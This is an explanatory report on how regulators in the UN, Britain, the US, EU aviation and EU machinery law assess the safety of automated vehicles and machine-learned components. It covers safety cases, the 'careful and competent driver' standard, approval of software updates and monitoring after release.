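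Assessing a safety case instead of relying on a fixed list of tests is sensible when a car will meet situations that can't all be listed in advance, since a manufacturer could tune its car to pass any fixed list. But approval then depends much more on the authority's judgement. Under the 1958 agreement, another country has to accept the result, even though it can't check a judgement about a safety case it hasn't read in the way it could repeat a braking test.

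Approval authorities may not be ready to audit how manufacturers develop AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* records a warning, in a proposal to the World Forum, that these authorities and their test services "lack a frame of reference" for such audits. A guidance document is meant to help, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, some weeks after the regulation takes effect. British officials have also found that some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions don't correspond to any requirement.

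### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The regulation requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they apply this requirement. They may compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour or combine several approaches. The draft does not rank these approaches.

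The choice can affect the result. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour, this driver needs 26 metres to stop, while an automated car with the same brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds needs about 15. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the reference driver hits them, so an automated car that also hits them could pass the comparison even though it could have stopped. An assessor who looks at behaviour might instead ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier because of the parked cars.

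The standard is higher than that of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million kilometres, and impaired or distracted driving accounts for 5 per cent of the distance and 40 per cent of the crashes. The other drivers then have about 1.26 crashes per million kilometres, so a car with 1.5 would beat the average driver but fail the standard. In practice, nobody has good figures for the distance that careful drivers cover, so a manufacturer can't look up the crash rate it has to beat.

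### Britain's draft principles

Britain plans to add a national step to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must also authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, guided by a Statement of Safety Principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

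The draft sets the same standard as the UN, that of "careful and competent human drivers". When an earlier government consulted on this standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a higher one. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes.

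The department also decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets such a target, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collisions can be counted only after authorisation. These are good reasons, given how far a car has to drive to demonstrate a low failure rate.

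The draft relies on behaviour that assessors can observe. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. In the Netherlands, the approval authority RDW is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to be admitted to driving examiner training.

The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This inference is the weak point of the draft, because a driving test supports a much weaker conclusion about a machine than about a person. Examiners know enough about people in general to be almost certain that someone who notices pedestrians for 40 minutes will notice one in an unusual coat the next day. A learned detector can do equally well in the test and still miss that pedestrian.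 The observed drive is still useful for finding bad driving, but the evidence about rare failures has to come from the safety case.

If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the draft also requires the data to come from comparable places and to sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A good record in Phoenix would therefore not be enough for London. Another principle rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so a manufacturer could not offset more injuries to wheelchair users with fewer injuries to passengers.

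The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, as the government announced in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The minister expects the full framework to be in place by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

### Federal rules in the United States

No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. Existing standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and windscreen wipers, so a car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet them all, whatever software drives it. The manufacturer can then certify the car without showing a federal regulator a safety case.

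Vehicles without manual controls have more trouble complying, because many standards assume that a person is driving. NHTSA is changing these standards one at a time. In March 2026 it proposed dropping the gear display requirement for driverless vehicles without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*). In June it proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in these vehicles (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). Both proposals are reasonable, since a gear display is useless to a computer, but neither provides evidence that the computer drives well.

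Until the standards change, manufacturers can apply for exemptions. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency seldom attached conditions to exemptions in the past, and those it set applied for the life of the vehicle. It now issues a separate operational authorization, which it can revise as the system changes. For example, a low-speed shuttle might start in one district and later get permission for faster roads. This approach, which applies only to vehicles that need an exemption, departs from the idea that a product stays the same after approval.

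NHTSA has also begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, and companies must report certain crashes to the agency. The American vote for the UN rules does not oblige the country to adopt them. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and if it decides it can't, it explains why in writing.

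Safety cases are currently voluntary at the US federal level. NHTSA plans new guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driverless operation, and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The dispute over Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance and does not make the car autonomous. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. The new UN rules exclude such systems, which come under UN Regulation 171 instead. Under the text of that regulation published by the European Union, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control".

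The system's approval in Europe led to a dispute in 2026 over whether the evidence was good enough and how much of it should be public. Evidence about a supervised system is particularly hard to interpret because the crash rate depends on both the software and the driver. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and drivers correct 999 out of 1,000, one mistake goes uncorrected every million kilometres. If the software stays the same but drivers come to trust it and correct only 99 out of 100, one goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres.

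A low crash rate can mean that the software is good or that the drivers supervising it are attentive. Their attention may fade over time, as the Uber operator's did in Tempe. To tell which explanation is right, an authority needs to know how often drivers intervene, why, and how this changes over months of use. Crash and kilometre totals do not include this information.

Manufacturers have some reason to keep detailed data from their competitors, and outsiders can misread isolated figures. But other countries have a strong interest in seeing the evidence behind a type approval, since they may have to decide whether to accept a system that someone else assessed. Publication also allows independent checks like the one Teoh and colleagues made of Waymo's crashes. An authority could address both sets of concerns by publishing its reasons and summary data while keeping the design confidential.

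### Learned components in aircraft

The problem is hardest for aviation authorities, because the evidence they usually rely on, such as MC/DC, reveals little about a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described a replacement called "learning assurance" in a concept paper it revised in 2024. Developers would have to show that their data are suitable, that they controlled the training process, that the model performs well on data not used in training, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. These requirements are similar to the stages of AMLAS.

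EASA classifies applications by how much they leave to the machine. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act more independently. Its 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before release. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal guidance for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes models that stay fixed from those that keep learning, and it intends to introduce AI in small steps.

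SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to give developers and regulators an agreed way to handle machine-learned components, as DO-178C does for conventional software.

Starting with systems that assist a pilot limits the harm a model can do only if the pilot notices the model's mistakes. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, but tested that assumption without the false warnings that pilots later faced. A regulator that relies on people to catch a model's mistakes also needs evidence that they can do so.

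### Machinery and the AI Act

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but requires an independent body to examine safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An example might be a system that learns to recognise workers and stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close.

The wording fits a system that keeps learning in the factory, so a manufacturer might argue that a detector with frozen parameters does not evolve and needs no outside examination. Exempting the frozen detector would be bad for safety, since it too lacks a complete specification and a fault model.

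The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including suitable data, records, human oversight and accuracy. Under the July 2026 amendment, the requirements for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. For some products, including cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the details to the products' own safety laws.

### What happens when the software changes

In 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval before release (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency added that developers would have to freeze and test such software first. On this view, a retrained detector would need approval as a new product, and a car that keeps learning on the road would need continuous approval, which rules out such cars in practice.

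| Regime | Updates after approval | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|
| UN type approval | New versions relevant to the approval need approval first | Excluded in practice |
| Britain | Conditions of authorisation can require companies to keep vehicles up to date | Not covered by the draft principles |
| United States | The manufacturer decides, subject to recall; terms for exempted vehicles can change | The same |
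| Aviation | Changes to the certified design need approval | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance |
| AI Act | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | Possible within limits assessed in advance |

Frequent updates make it expensive to approve each version and leave too little time to learn how safe it is. Even 1,000 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would need more than a month to cover the 11.5 million failure-free kilometres in the earlier test example, so monthly updates would replace each version before the test was finished.

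In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers should not need a new approval for each model update if an authority has audited how they manage data, training, tests and changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would save a lot of work and let manufacturers correct dangerous errors quickly. But it relies on evidence about the development process, which is weakest for learned components. The proposal would be easier to defend if each update also had to pass a fixed set of difficult recorded scenes that the manufacturer could not use for training.

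The AI Act's exception for planned changes works well when engineers can predict the effects. Suppose version B's code may adjust, within fixed limits, the score below which it discards boxes. Raising that score can only remove boxes and lowering it can only add them, so engineers can test the detector at both limits and know that the number of missed pedestrians will lie between the two results. They can't set such limits for retraining the whole network, which may improve some detections and worsen others.

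Monitoring after release is supposed to catch what approval missed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead. By this measure, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time.

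A measure of this quality might flag 80 per cent of crashes along with 20 per cent of normal driving. If a car crashes once in a million kilometres, a monitor that uses the measure to judge each kilometre separately would raise about 200,000 false alarms for each crash. The measure could still show that one software version follows other cars more closely than the previous version, but it would be little help when the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

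### Problems left for the next phase

A UN group is to propose amendments by January 2029. Its work list includes end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The current rules allow manufacturers to submit a safety case for an end-to-end system, so authorities may have to judge one before they have agreed on any specific requirements for them.

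The group will also reconsider what a car should do when it can't continue. British officials have raised questions about how manufacturers assess the risk of stopping after a collision or fault, which was the problem in the Cruise case. Another British paper considers letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeated assessments for different models, but the paper warns that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The authority would also still have to examine the combination of system and car, because a system that is safe in a small car may be dangerous in a heavier one that takes longer to stop.

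### The legal status of STPA

Under the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, authorities assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. The rules name STPA, FMEA and fault trees as analyses a manufacturer may use, and also allow similar methods. UN Regulation 171 takes the same approach to driver assistance. In the United States, a manufacturer can certify a car without giving NHTSA a hazard analysis.

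It is about right not to require a single method, since STPA and FMEA each find hazards that the other misses. A legal duty to use one method could encourage companies to produce the required tables and stop there. Authorities would gain more by asking how the manufacturer looked for dangerous interactions and which ones it found. An STPA is a convenient record for them to check, because each constraint can be traced to a hazard and a loss.

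Analysts can also apply the method to the approval process, as El Badaoui and colleagues did by including the British aviation regulator among their controllers. In NHTSA's new exemption process, the agency's control actions are the permissions it grants, and its feedback is largely what manufacturers report. One unsafe control action would be letting a fleet expand into a snowy city when its cars cannot reliably detect pedestrians in snow. A likely loss scenario is that the agency permits the expansion because every report it has received came from dry roads.
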